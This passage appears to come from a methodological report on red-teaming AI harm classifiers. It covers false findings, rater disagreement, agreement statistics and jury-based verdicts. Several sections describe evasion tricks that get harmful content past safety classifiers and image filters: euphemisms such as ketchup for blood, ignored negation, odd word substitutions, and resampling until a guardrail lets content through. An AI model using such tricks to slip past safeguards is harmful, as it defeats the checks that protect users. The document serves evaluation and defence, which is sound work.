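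The 69% for prompts overstates the classifier's errors. One prompt asked for a "sleeping horse in ketchup", and its author explained that the picture resembled a dead horse in blood. The raters saw the prompt and image together, so they may have judged what the author intended, while the text classifier had only the words. A prompt also counted as safe only if at least three of the five raters called it safe, so a prompt with two "safe" answers and three "unsure" ones counted as unsafe. As in Redwood's final test, how uncertain answers were counted affected the error rate.

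Human agreement also fell as the hate-speech entries became subtler. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on the same scale as Fleiss' kappa, was 0.815 in the second round, 0.55 in the third and 0.52 in the fourth. In the later rounds, annotators took inspiration from real hateful content and wrote more implicit hostility.

In the image competition, agreement between participants and raters depended on the type of harm. At least three of the five raters found the reported harm in 214 of the 322 pairs submitted as violent or graphic, but in only 3 of the 407 submitted as stereotypes or bias. Quaye and colleagues note that their 14 professional raters were probably much less diverse than the participants, so the participants were not necessarily wrong.

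Both projects also had searchers who repeated themselves. Some hate-speech annotators wrote one insulting sentence and changed only the group it named, partly to cover many groups and partly to raise their success rate. Vidgen and colleagues banned such templates. In the image competition, one participant contributed about 37% of all submissions.

Five raters judged each submission to the competition, and a participant earned 0.2 points for each rater who found the prompt safe and the image unsafe. To discourage repetition, the team multiplied the total by a score for the variety of that participant's prompts. A harm search could use the same rule by awarding points for each fresh rater who disagrees with the target model's verdict.

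### What people and programs find

Comparing human and automated searchers fairly is difficult. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a study of attacks on language models' defenses, notes that participants in open competitions range from experts to beginners who submit attacks almost at random. Their average success rate can therefore understate how well a skilled person searches. Programs often make many times more attempts than people, so they can find many cases per hour even when few attempts succeed. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that red teaming has no standard definition of success.

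*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared manual and automated attempts at the same computer security challenges. Automated attempts succeeded more often on most challenges, especially those that required systematic exploration or pattern matching. People sometimes did better on challenges that required creative reasoning. These results may not carry over to harm judgments, because a security challenge usually has a definite solution, while the outcome of a harm search depends on what raters say.

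In the image competition, people contributed knowledge of how things look and what phrases imply. Participants replaced blood with ketchup or red wine. They also found that image generators often ignore negation. For example, the prompt "a slightly stubbed toe, nothing gory" produced a bloody picture. Other participants used phrases that have a hidden meaning in one culture but look harmless elsewhere. Few of these ideas were on the organizers' original list of attack strategies. An automated search can find such cases only if its generator proposes them and its stand-in judge recognizes the harm.

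People search slowly and miss combinations of words that seem pointless. No contractor would have guessed the odd wording that got Redwood's exploding-heart example past the classifier. Ziegler estimates that a text like the exploding-eyes variant would have taken much more painstaking work without the tools, because the writer had to go through it several times, replacing many words with whatever lowered the score most. But the replacement tool could not detect whether a sentence still described an injury, so the writer had to check this after every change.

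*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends a similar combination because manual testing is slow and inconsistent and can miss some routes of attack. Of the 15 red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025), 11 had high expectations of automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. One explained that detecting harmful content often takes human thinking.

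A fair comparison for harm verdicts would give people, programs and people with tools the same budget, and have the same fresh raters judge all the finds without knowing their source. Counting only distinct, confirmed cases would penalize borderline finds and repeated tricks. Against Redwood's final classifier, a contractor with tools would need about 43 hours to produce 100 finds at 26 minutes each, not counting the time others would spend rating them.

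## Why a search also collects false findings

Other labelers rejected more than half of the snippets that Redwood's contractors first submitted as injuries, although the contractors had read every one. An automated search submits scenarios that nobody has read, so its share of false findings can be much higher. Some come from faulty scenarios or careless ratings, but a search would produce false findings even without these faults, because it keeps the scenarios with the largest measured gaps, and a gap can be large because of measurement error.

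### Picking the largest gaps

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions in general. In one example, someone chooses among three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each option's estimated value is right on average, with a standard deviation of 1. But the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so if the person picks the option with the highest estimate, it is worth 0.85 less than estimated on average.

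The effect grows with the number of scenarios searched. Suppose the target model agrees perfectly with people on every scenario, and the stand-in's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest measured gap then averages 0.32 among 1,000 scenarios and 0.49 among a million, although no real gap exists.

When some gaps are real, the largest measured ones still tend to overstate them, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Let $\Delta = h(s) - q(s)$ be the true gap and $x = \hat h(s) - q(s)$ the measured one. If the true gaps and the errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances $\sigma_\Delta^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, the expected true gap is

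$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta \mid x] = \frac{\sigma_\Delta^2}{\sigma_\Delta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}\, x .$$

With $\sigma_\Delta = 0.1$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon = 0.2$, the fraction is one fifth, so a measured gap of 0.7 corresponds to an expected true gap of 0.14. On familiar scenarios, the stand-in's error might be only 0.1. The fraction is then one half, so a measured gap of 0.4 corresponds to an expected true gap of 0.20. The tester should have people rate the familiar scenario first, even though its measured gap is smaller.

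Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustments of this kind, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart, a result that still held after their 2007 correction fixed an error in the original simulation. However, if most gaps are close to zero and a few are very large, the normal distribution fits harm verdicts poorly and it is easier to count cases.

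### How many flagged cases are real

Take a search over 1,000,000 scenarios in which every verdict is either "harmful" or "safe". The target model is wrong on 0.1% of them and the stand-in judge on 2%, independently. The search flags a scenario when the two disagree, which happens when exactly one of them is wrong:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{target wrong, stand-in right:}&\quad 1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.98 = 980,\\
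\text{target right, stand-in wrong:}&\quad 1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.999 \times 0.02 = 19{,}980.
\end{aligned}$$

Only 4.7% of the 20,960 flagged cases are real findings. The stand-in is right 98% of the time, but it is wrong twenty times as often as the target, so most disagreements are the stand-in's mistakes.

Now three people rate each flagged case, and the tester keeps it if the majority disagrees with the target. Suppose each rater has a 90% chance of giving the answer that most of the population would give after a careful reading. If the raters err independently, the majority is right with probability $0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$. Three new people then rate the cases the tester kept.

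| Stage | Real cases | False cases | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the search | 980 | 19,980 | 4.7% |
| Kept by the first panel | 953 | 559 | 63% |
| Kept by both panels | 926 | 16 | 98% |

Each panel multiplies the odds that a case is real by $0.972/0.028$, or about 35. The two panels need about 67,400 ratings, or 1,120 hours at a minute each. The second panel needs few ratings because the first has already removed most of the false cases. Having five people rate every flagged case once would take 104,800 ratings, and only 85% of the cases they kept would be real.

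Selection also biases the votes used to decide which cases to keep. A case is more likely to be kept if all three raters happened to call it "harmful" than if any of them happened to call it "safe". To estimate what share of people consider the kept cases harmful, testers need additional ratings that weren't used to select them.

### When raters make the same mistake

The calculation assumes that raters err independently, but they often don't, because they all read the same text. For example, a scenario might describe a technician cutting the power to a hospital ward's ventilators, and mention near the beginning that the ward is empty. Raters who skim it will call the action harmful, and a new panel will make the same mistake as the first.

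Suppose 5% of scenarios mislead every rater in this way, and raters err independently on the rest. To keep each rater's overall accuracy at 90%, the error rate on the rest must be about 5.3%. The first panel then keeps 924 real cases and 1,151 false ones, so 45% are real. The second panel raises that share only to 48%. More panels would barely increase it, because about 1,000 of the false cases mislead every rater and so pass every panel. The share could reach 90% only if fewer than about 0.5% of all scenarios were misleading in this way.

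More false cases get through if whatever misleads people also misleads the stand-in. If people would misread a fifth of the scenarios the stand-in got wrong, nearly 4,000 false cases would pass every panel.

Even unanimous raters can be wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) had people correct the labels of standard test data, and found some "corrected" labels that were wrong even though all five reviewers had agreed. They describe such cases as rare. A different kind of check helps more than extra raters when raters share a mistake. The tester could ask the second panel to write down who is harmed and how, or could state the overlooked fact at the end of the scenario and see whether the answers change.

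### Sources of false findings and their checks

| Source | What goes wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Label drift | An edit changes whether the action is harmful | New raters judge the edited text without seeing the original |
| Incoherent text | The text describes no clear or possible action | Raters can answer "cannot judge", and the tester drops such cases |
| Stand-in error | The stand-in misjudges a scenario that the target gets right | Fresh raters judge every case the search reports |
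| Careless rating | Raters skim the text or misunderstand the question | Practice items, hidden scenarios with obvious answers, and response times |
| Unstable model output | The target's verdict was unusual in the run that the search kept | The tester repeats the query many times, with small rewordings |

How much a second automatic judge helps depends on how many of the first judge's mistakes it repeats. If it also has an error rate of 2% and errs independently, it cuts the 19,980 false cases in the example to 400, and 71% of the remaining cases are real. If it repeats half of the first judge's mistakes, 9,990 false cases remain and only 9% of the remaining cases are real. The second result is more realistic, because Hossain and colleagues found that strong models often make the same errors.

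Raters need an option for texts that make no sense. For *Paved with True Intents*, annotators could mark a prompt for removal if it was nonsensical, repeated or too ambiguous to judge. The team removed 11.4% of the annotations, mostly because of these marks. If the form had accepted only "safe" or "harmful", annotators would have had to label these prompts anyway. They spent a median of 57 seconds on a prompt, and half of the annotations took between 34 and 94 seconds, so an answer after five seconds would be suspicious.

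A search can collect false findings when the target's verdict on the same action varies from run to run. Suppose the verdict on a harmful action averages 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the guardrail blocks anything at or above 0.20. A single query falls below the threshold about 11% of the time, so a search that scores 50 nearly identical versions of the action is almost certain to find one that gets through. If the tester runs that version again, the verdict will usually be above the threshold. The case still matters, because a guardrail that queries the model only once will let such an action through about 11% of the time. But the tester should report that rate instead of the single lowest verdict.

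Switching off the randomness in a model's output makes its answer repeatable, but not necessarily typical. A small change in wording may still reverse the verdict, so testers also need to try paraphrases.

### Edited text under human review

Studies of adversarial text, meaning text altered to make a model fail, give an idea of how common label drift is. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two programs, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, that swap words for supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. In one example, the swaps changed a film review's praise for a "riveting" and "surprisingly romantic" ride into a description of a "baffling" and "surprisingly sappy" motorbike. The classifier switched from positive to negative, as most human readers would.

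People rated whether such changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below the 4 that Morris and colleagues consider the minimum. When people saw a mixture of real sentences and ones altered by TextFooler, they told them apart correctly 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

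The team then restricted TextFooler's search with a grammar checker and stricter similarity limits based on human judgments. Ratings of how well the edits preserved meaning rose to about 4, and the attack's success rate fell from between 85% and 95% to between 5% and 15%, depending on the dataset. Some of the lost successes were valid, since strict limits also reject some good edits. Still, the original rates greatly overstated how often a rewording that preserves meaning defeats these classifiers.

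Lenient limits also distort comparisons between search methods. TextFooler's developers reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but when Morris and colleagues gave both methods the same limits, GeneticAttack succeeded more often. TextFooler's advantage came from accepting looser synonyms. A generator of harm scenarios can likewise appear better than others because it produces more false findings, which is a reason to compare generators only on cases that people have confirmed.

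The wording of the question also matters. Earlier studies asked people how similar the original and edited texts were. Morris and colleagues suspect that people call two sentences similar when they differ in only a few words, even if those words change the meaning. With harm scenarios, testers can avoid the problem by asking whether the action in the edited text is harmful, without mentioning the original.

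In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a test set from many kinds of adversarial text, including the output of eight automatic attacks, for tasks such as recognizing paraphrases. They report that about 90% of the automatically generated examples either changed the meaning or misled people too. Automatic filters first removed 60% to 80% of the examples because they did not fool other models or the attack had changed too many words. Five people then judged each remaining example. In 30% to 40% of cases, fewer than four of them agreed, and in another 20% to 30%, they clearly agreed on a new label. People therefore rejected 50% to 70% of the examples they saw, which is less than the 90% figure suggests. Some of the examples without agreement may be contested rather than faulty.

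One of the automatic filters, which kept only examples that fooled three models, may have increased the share of label drift. An edit that changes the correct answer should change every competent model's answer, so it easily passes this filter. In a harm search, a case on which several models change their verdict therefore needs a human check as much as any other.

### Mistakes in the original labels

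A search that edits rated scenarios also inherits any mistakes in the ratings. Northcutt and colleagues looked for labeling mistakes in ten widely used sets of images, texts and sounds. An algorithm flagged examples where a model's prediction conflicted with the stored label, and five people reviewed each flagged example. For two very large sets, they reviewed only a random sample of the flagged examples. On average across the sets, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, ranging from 15% for handwritten digits to 90% for sound recordings.

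The review rule counts a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five reviewers support it, even if no other label has a majority. Of 1,310 flagged film reviews, 725 counted as errors, but in 552 of those no answer had a majority. A majority chose the opposite label in only 173 cases, or 13% of the flagged reviews. The reviewers could also see which label the model preferred and typical examples of that label, which may have influenced them. Raters in a harm search should therefore not see the target model's verdict.

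When the target contradicts an existing rating, the tester has reason to doubt both and should have people re-rate the seed and rate the edited version. A larger rating predictor may not solve the problem. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduced systematic label errors more closely than smaller ones, and therefore scored lower on those examples after people corrected the labels.

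### Error rates on safety data

For *Paved with True Intents*, annotators relabeled WildGuardMix and reversed 27.5% of the harm labels. They found more mistakes on prompts that the original dataset marked as adversarial, many of which disguise what the user wants, changing the label from safe to harmful for 18.7% of these prompts and 7.0% of the others. The paper describes these figures as shares of the prompts originally labeled safe, but they fit its overall total only as shares of all prompts in each group.

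Both figures are probably higher than they would be for typical prompts, because the team had selected prompts for which a set of classifiers gave uncertain results. Most of these prompts had only one rater. Where there were several, their agreement was moderate (Cohen's kappa, a measure for pairs of raters on the same scale as Fleiss' kappa, was 0.55), so some of the changes may be new mistakes. But even a fraction of this error rate is a problem in a search for false alarms, because when a disguised harmful request is labeled "safe", a target model that correctly flags it appears to have raised a false alarm.

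A search can also collect a false finding when the label was made for a different text from the one the classifier judged. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) tested safety classifiers on 42,899 chatbot replies, but took the labels from the prompts without checking the replies. A polite refusal of a harmful request is then labelled harmful, and a classifier that judges it harmless appears to be wrong.

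Automatic judges may err mostly in one direction. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on 200 chatbot replies, half of which it had judged safe and half unsafe. Two of the researchers labeled the replies without seeing its answers. Of the 100 replies it had judged safe, 13 were harmful, while only 1 of the 100 it had judged unsafe was safe. It agreed with the human labels on 93% of the replies, the highest rate of the four judges tested. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with people on 82%.

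If such a judge stood in for human judgment in a search for false clearances, the search would miss many real cases. Most of the cases it did report could also be wrong, even though only 1% of the judge's flags are false. Suppose the judge flags 10,000 scenarios, 100 of which are harmless. The target model correctly clears those 100 and wrongly clears 10 of the 9,900 harmful ones. The search reports all 110 as disagreements, but only 10 of them, about 9%, are real false clearances.

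Whether a judge errs more by flagging harmless content or by missing harmful content can also depend on the judge and the material. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people rejected about half of a judge's flags. Testers therefore need to measure both kinds of error on the scenarios their own search produces, because an overall agreement rate does not distinguish them.

### Agreement on ordinary scenarios

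Studies often support their labels by reporting how well raters agree on a random sample. This figure is too optimistic for a search. Suppose 95% of ordinary scenarios are easy and 5% are hard, and raters are 99% accurate on the easy ones and 60% accurate on the hard ones. Two raters would agree on 96% of a random sample. But a search concentrates on hard scenarios, where both models and people make mistakes. If every flagged case is hard, two raters agree only 52% of the time, and a majority of three is right 65% of the time. In the example of a million scenarios, only 14% of the cases that pass both panels would then be real, instead of 98%.

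*Adversarial GLUE* provides a real example. To qualify, its raters had to answer at least 85% of 20 ordinary practice items correctly. On the adversarial text, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa), averaged over the attacks, was between 0.11 and 0.38, depending on the task. After Wang and colleagues removed the items without a clear majority and those whose label had changed, agreement was between 0.44 and 0.67. Agreement rises automatically when someone discards the items on which people disagree, even though the raters are no more reliable than before.

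Automatic judges also disagree with each other. Jeon and colleagues had seven of them label about 563,000 chatbot replies to adversarial prompts. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.23 overall and only 0.095 on a type of attack that splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. They then kept only the replies that all seven judges called safe or at least five called harmful, which removed 45% of the data and raised kappa to 0.805. They use a majority vote to average out the judges' individual biases, but they also found that judges that check for compliance with a request differ systematically from judges that check for listed types of harm. The result of a vote therefore depends partly on how many of each kind are on the panel.

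High agreement between people and a model judge on one question is not evidence that they agree on another. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) reports that people agreed with a model judge on 95% to 96% of 100 items when judging whether an answer matched a reference text. The benchmark's harm labels come from a vote of three other automatic judges, so the agreement figure does not apply to them.

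To find out how reliable raters are on searched scenarios, testers can mix the candidate cases with controls from the same search, without telling the raters which is which. The controls come from the same generator and have the same style and surprising details, but both the target and the stand-in called them safe. If the raters judge 5% of the controls harmful, they would probably also confirm a similar share of the stand-in's false flags, or about 1,000 cases in the earlier example. Testers can then closely examine the controls that raters judged harmful, because each is either a mistake by the raters or a harm that both models missed.

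## Telling a model's error from disagreement among raters

Raters can disagree about a candidate case even when its wording has passed every check. Suppose a care robot locks the front door at night because its owner, who has dementia, has twice wandered into traffic. The target model gives a 0.05 probability of harm, and 11 of 20 raters call the action harmful. Majority rule makes this a false clearance, but nine raters judged the action not harmful, and another 20 people could easily have produced the opposite majority. Testers need to know why the raters disagree before they call the verdict an error.

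### Four reasons why ratings spread

Raters may disagree because some were careless, the scenario is ambiguous, the question is unclear, or their values or experience differ. Each cause requires a different test.

| Cause | In the example | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Some raters overlooked the dementia | Ask the same people again after a few weeks | Their answers change at random |
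| Ambiguous scenario | The text omits whether the door opens in a fire | Write a clarified version for each reading | Raters agree within each version |
| Unclear question | "Harmful" could mean injury or loss of freedom | Ask about each meaning separately | Raters agree on each narrower question |
| Values or experience | Raters weigh safety against freedom differently | Compare groups, such as family carers and people with early dementia | Answers are stable over time but differ between groups |

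Raters' written reasons help testers decide which test to run. A rater who writes "he could die in a fire" has made an assumption about the door, while one who writes "nobody may lock up an adult" is expressing a value. Disagreement can have several causes at once, so testers should deal with carelessness and unclear wording before they compare groups. Otherwise, two groups may seem to differ in their values when they have only read the text differently.

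Questions about safety are often broad. One question in *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models predict people's answers, asks whether a chatbot's reply is unsafe for any reason, such as violence, unsafe advice, stereotypes or false claims. A rater thinking mainly of violence can answer differently from one thinking mainly of false claims, even though they would agree if asked about each harm separately.

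### Three problems with the same agreement coefficient

An agreement coefficient corrects raw agreement for chance. Let $p_o$ be the share of scenarios on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree if they answered at random but gave each answer as often as before. Cohen's kappa is then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The correction for chance agreement is large when one answer dominates. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) includes this case among the paradoxes of agreement statistics. Suppose two raters each call 3% of scenarios harmful, but only 1% of scenarios are called harmful by both. They agree on 96% of all scenarios, but chance alone would give 94.2%, so kappa is only 0.31.

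A coefficient also reduces every kind of disagreement to one number. In each of these three invented sets, half the answers are "harmful", so chance agreement is 50%.

| What divides the raters | Two raters agree | Kappa | One rater, asked twice, agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater gives the wrong answer 10% of the time | 82% | 0.64 | 82%, the same on every scenario |
| 36% of the scenarios are ambiguous, and raters guess on those | 82% | 0.64 | 82% overall, 50% on the ambiguous ones |
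| Two equally large groups hold opposite views on 36% of the scenarios | 82% | 0.64 | 100% |

In the first set, the majority of a large panel is almost always right. The second set needs better texts. In the third, extra ratings will not produce agreement, however many the tester collects, and the majority depends on how many people the tester recruits from each group. All three sets have the same kappa, but their repeat ratings differ.

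### Asking the same person twice

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, used repeat ratings to separate stable opinions from noise. They define a person's primary label as the answer that person would give most often after rating the same item attentively many times. Let $p_{\text{flip}}$ be the probability that a single answer differs from it. On a yes-or-no question, two answers from one person conflict if exactly one of them has flipped, so the rate of self-contradiction $r$ is

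$$r = 2\,p_{\text{flip}}\,(1 - p_{\text{flip}}), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p_{\text{flip}} = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2r}}{2}.$$

If $h_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed share of "harmful" answers, the estimated share of people whose primary label is "harmful" is

$$h^* = \frac{h_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{flip}}}{1 - 2\,p_{\text{flip}}},$$

limited to values between 0 and 1. The team applied the method to a set of 1.8 million online comments with toxicity ratings, which contained 100,696 repeat ratings. On comments that 55% to 60% of raters had called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so $p_{\text{flip}}$ is 0.176. An observed share of 60% then becomes 65%, which means that about a third of people really do hold the minority view. With the same flip rate, an observed share of 15% would become zero, because slips alone could account for it.

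The correction changes how good a classifier appears to be. A common score is the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. On this score, one toxicity classifier got 0.973 against majority labels but 0.726 against individual raters' estimated primary labels. An ideal classifier that always predicted the majority label would get only 0.734 against those individual labels, so nearly all of the shortfall from a perfect score comes from disagreement among people.

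The share of disagreement that is noise varies by task. When people rated web pages for adult content, removing the noise raised the ideal classifier's accuracy only from 79.1% to 79.5%, so most of the disagreement reflected settled opinions. For article credibility, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 62.6%, but the data included no repeat ratings, so the team had to estimate the noise from patterns across raters.

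The method removes only part of the noise. In 2,662 cases, one person had rated the same comment at least three times, so Gordon and colleagues could use that person's most frequent answer as the primary label. The correction closed about a quarter of the gap in measured accuracy between single ratings and these labels. It also assumes that raters change their answers at random. If a rater misreads a scenario the same way twice, the formula treats the two identical answers as a stable opinion.

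### Asking raters for their reasons

Raters' written reasons can show such a misreading. In the earlier ventilator example, a rater who writes "the patients would suffocate" has missed that the ward is empty.

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for telling labeling errors from disagreement among annotators. Four annotators labeled 500 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, deciding whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it or does neither. They wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, each of them read all 1,933 pairs of labels and reasons, with names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense. A label counts as an error if nobody who chose it still accepts their own reason.

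According to the text in one item, newspaper inserts may cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator thought the statement followed from the text and gave the reason "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper". All four annotators, including the one who wrote it, later rejected this reason.

By this definition, 129 of the 878 different labels were errors. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the team removed answers that the annotators who gave them later rejected. It reached 0.69 when the team kept only answers that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Part of the rise is automatic, as in *Adversarial GLUE*, but the items still had an average of 1.50 accepted labels after the first check and 1.28 after the second, so the annotators accepted more than one answer for many of them.

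Unpopular labels were often not errors in a study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues. They ranked labels by how few of 100 crowd workers had chosen them for the same item, and only 35 of the 100 least popular labels were errors. When they ranked the labels by how few approvals other annotators had given the reasons for them, 47 of the first 100 were errors. GPT-4, a 2023 model that also read the reasons, found 46. Testers who discard minority votes as mistakes would therefore discard many legitimate opinions.

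Annotators in this procedure saw everyone's reasons before they reviewed their own, so some may have given up a defensible view. Others may have held on to a mistake. The two rounds also took each annotator about 41 hours, or roughly 20 minutes of work per item across the four annotators, so testers would reserve the procedure for cases that still divide a panel. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same ratings, from both rounds, to estimate how difficult each item is and how consistently each annotator differs from the others.

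### Sorting candidates into confirmed, contested and rejected

Even when raters are careful, a small panel can make a contested case look clear. Suppose the population is evenly split on 1,000 scenarios. The probability that five random raters all answer "harmful" is $(1/2)^5 = 1/32$, so about 31 scenarios will look unanimously harmful. A search that keeps the largest gaps between the model and the panel will keep these. If five new raters judge the 31, about one scenario will get five "harmful" answers again.

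Requiring two unanimous panels removes almost all contested cases, but it also removes most real ones. If 90% of the population would call an action harmful, five raters are unanimous 59% of the time, and two panels of five only 35% of the time. A larger second panel with a less strict standard works better. For a search that looks for false clearances, the rule could be:

1. Five raters judge each candidate. If all five answer "safe", the tester rejects it.
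2. Otherwise, 20 new raters judge it, and the tester ignores the first five answers.
3. If at least 16 of the 20 answer "harmful", the case is confirmed. If at least 16 answer "safe", the tester rejects it. Any other result makes it contested.

For false alarms, "harmful" and "safe" are reversed. An "unsure" answer counts toward neither threshold of 16, so many such answers make a case contested. The probabilities below assume that every rater answers "harmful" or "safe" and that the raters are an independent random sample.

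| Population that would answer "harmful" | Confirmed | Contested | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95.7% | 4.3% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 23.7% | 76.1% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 95.7% | 3.7% |
| 30% | under 0.1% | 63.4% | 36.6% |
| 10% | under 0.1% | 1.8% | 98.2% |

If a scenario is confirmed when at least 16 of 20 new raters call it harmful, about six of every 1,000 evenly split scenarios will be confirmed by chance. That rate may be too high if the search collects many contested scenarios. For example, if it flags 10,000 evenly split scenarios and only 100 that 90% of people condemn, the tester will confirm about 60 contested cases and 96 real errors. Requiring a second new panel of 20 to meet the same threshold would leave about 92 real errors and probably no contested cases.

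Careless answers push clear cases into the contested group. If raters flip one answer in ten, a scenario that 95% of people would condemn gets only 86% "harmful" answers on average. The chance that at least 16 of 20 raters answer "harmful" then falls from 99.7% to 86%. Testers can estimate this effect from repeat ratings. For a contested case, they can also collect raters' reasons and write clarified versions of the scenario. Each clarified version is a new scenario, so the target model must judge it and new raters must rate it.

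### The choice of rater population

All these percentages refer to one population, and another may give a different result. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected enough safety ratings to compare groups. In 350 conversations, people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and 123 raters in the United States judged the last reply in each. The team excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. For a second set of 990 conversations, raters in the United States and India provided 60 to 70 ratings each.

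In the first set, just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The majority of raters disagreed with in-house safety experts on 34% of the conversations. In 30%, only the experts considered the reply unsafe, and in 4%, only the majority did. A target model that always matched the majority would have no false clearances by the raters' standard, but would wrongly clear 30% of all the conversations by the experts' standard. The experts also write rating guidelines, so they may have understood "unsafe" differently from the raters.

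The groups also differed in how much their members agreed with one another, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed significantly more than other groups as measured by a reliability coefficient, while White raters agreed most as measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. The rankings can differ like this if members of one group give the same answer to most items, because a coefficient that corrects for chance treats much of that agreement as expected by chance.

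Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from errors and poor task design. Their way of combining answers could magnify errors, because it counted a rater as calling a reply unsafe if they answered "yes" to any of 16 questions. A rater with a 2% chance of accidentally answering "yes" to each question would seem careful but still be counted as calling 28% of harmless replies unsafe.

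*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the user explicitly choose which population's judgments determine the verdict. Its model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a comment. The user specifies the makeup of a jury of 12, for instance six women and six men. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit this description, predicts their ratings and combines them into a verdict.

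On a five-point toxicity scale from 0 to 4, the jury model's predictions for individual annotators were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that gives one answer for everybody. A version that was given only each annotator's groups was off by 0.81, so people within a group differed considerably. The standard classifier's error also varied by group, averaging 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators. The jury model reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

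The team asked moderators of online communities to design juries and analyzed 16 of them. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members that the original annotators had, and they changed the verdict on 14% of the comments. The system can also search for the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its verdict, which is a useful test for contested cases. Suppose 70% of patients and 30% of nurses would call an action harmful. With seven patients and five nurses, the expected share is 53%, but giving two of the patients' seats to nurses lowers it to 47% and reverses the verdict.

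A predicted jury only stands in for real raters, and it may match the chosen population poorly. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven reward models with surveys of people's opinions. In one dataset, the models' match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. In another, the models tended to match the same groups well or poorly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. Using several such models would not correct a bias that they share.

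### Comparing the target with smoothed ratings

When testers have many scenarios but few ratings for each, they can learn more from all the ratings together than from each panel alone. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) use this idea in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* to improve simple models of human choice. They train a flexible machine-learning model on a large set of human answers, then compare the simple model with the flexible model's predictions instead of the raw data. They do this to find errors that the simple model could have avoided, which they call regret.

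For harm verdicts, the target model takes the place of the simple one. Let $y(s)$ be the observed share of "harmful" answers, with random error of variance $\sigma^2$ around the true share $h(s)$. The average squared difference between the ratings and the target's verdicts is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - q)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(h - q)^2\big] + \sigma^2 .$$

If a rating predictor $\hat h$ replaces the raw ratings, it becomes

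$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat h - q)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(h - q)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[2(h - q)(\hat h - h) + (\hat h - h)^2\big] .$$

According to the paper, the smoothed differences follow the true ones more closely if the last term is smaller than $\sigma^2$. When five raters judge a scenario that splits opinion evenly, $\sigma^2$ is $0.25/5 = 0.05$. If the predictor's errors are unrelated to the true gap, its typical error must then be below 0.22 for smoothing to help. With 100 raters, it must be below 0.05, so smoothing helps most when panels are small.

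Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should kill when it cannot spare everyone. They used about 15 million decisions, each between two groups of pedestrians. The simple model gave each kind of pedestrian a value and added penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally.

In the dilemma with the largest raw difference, 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans rather than a dog and three cats. The simple model had predicted 11.5% and the neural network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of people chose to kill the humans, so the 99.4% figure was probably wrong. Random sampling of 649 people would usually shift the result by only one or two percentage points, so something else, perhaps a recording fault, must have distorted it, although Agrawal and colleagues call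 it noise. Comparing the dilemma with similar ones revealed the problem, which a larger panel might not have done.

The largest smoothed differences were more informative. They involved humans crossing illegally and animals crossing legally. In one dilemma, the simple model predicted that 70% of people would kill the human, while the network predicted 27% and the actual share was 30%. The team therefore added a rule that favors humans over animals. After four rounds of changes, the simple model predicted individual choices as accurately as the network (76.8%, up from 75.6%). Because people disagreed, predicting the majority choice in every dilemma would have been right only 80.4% of the time.

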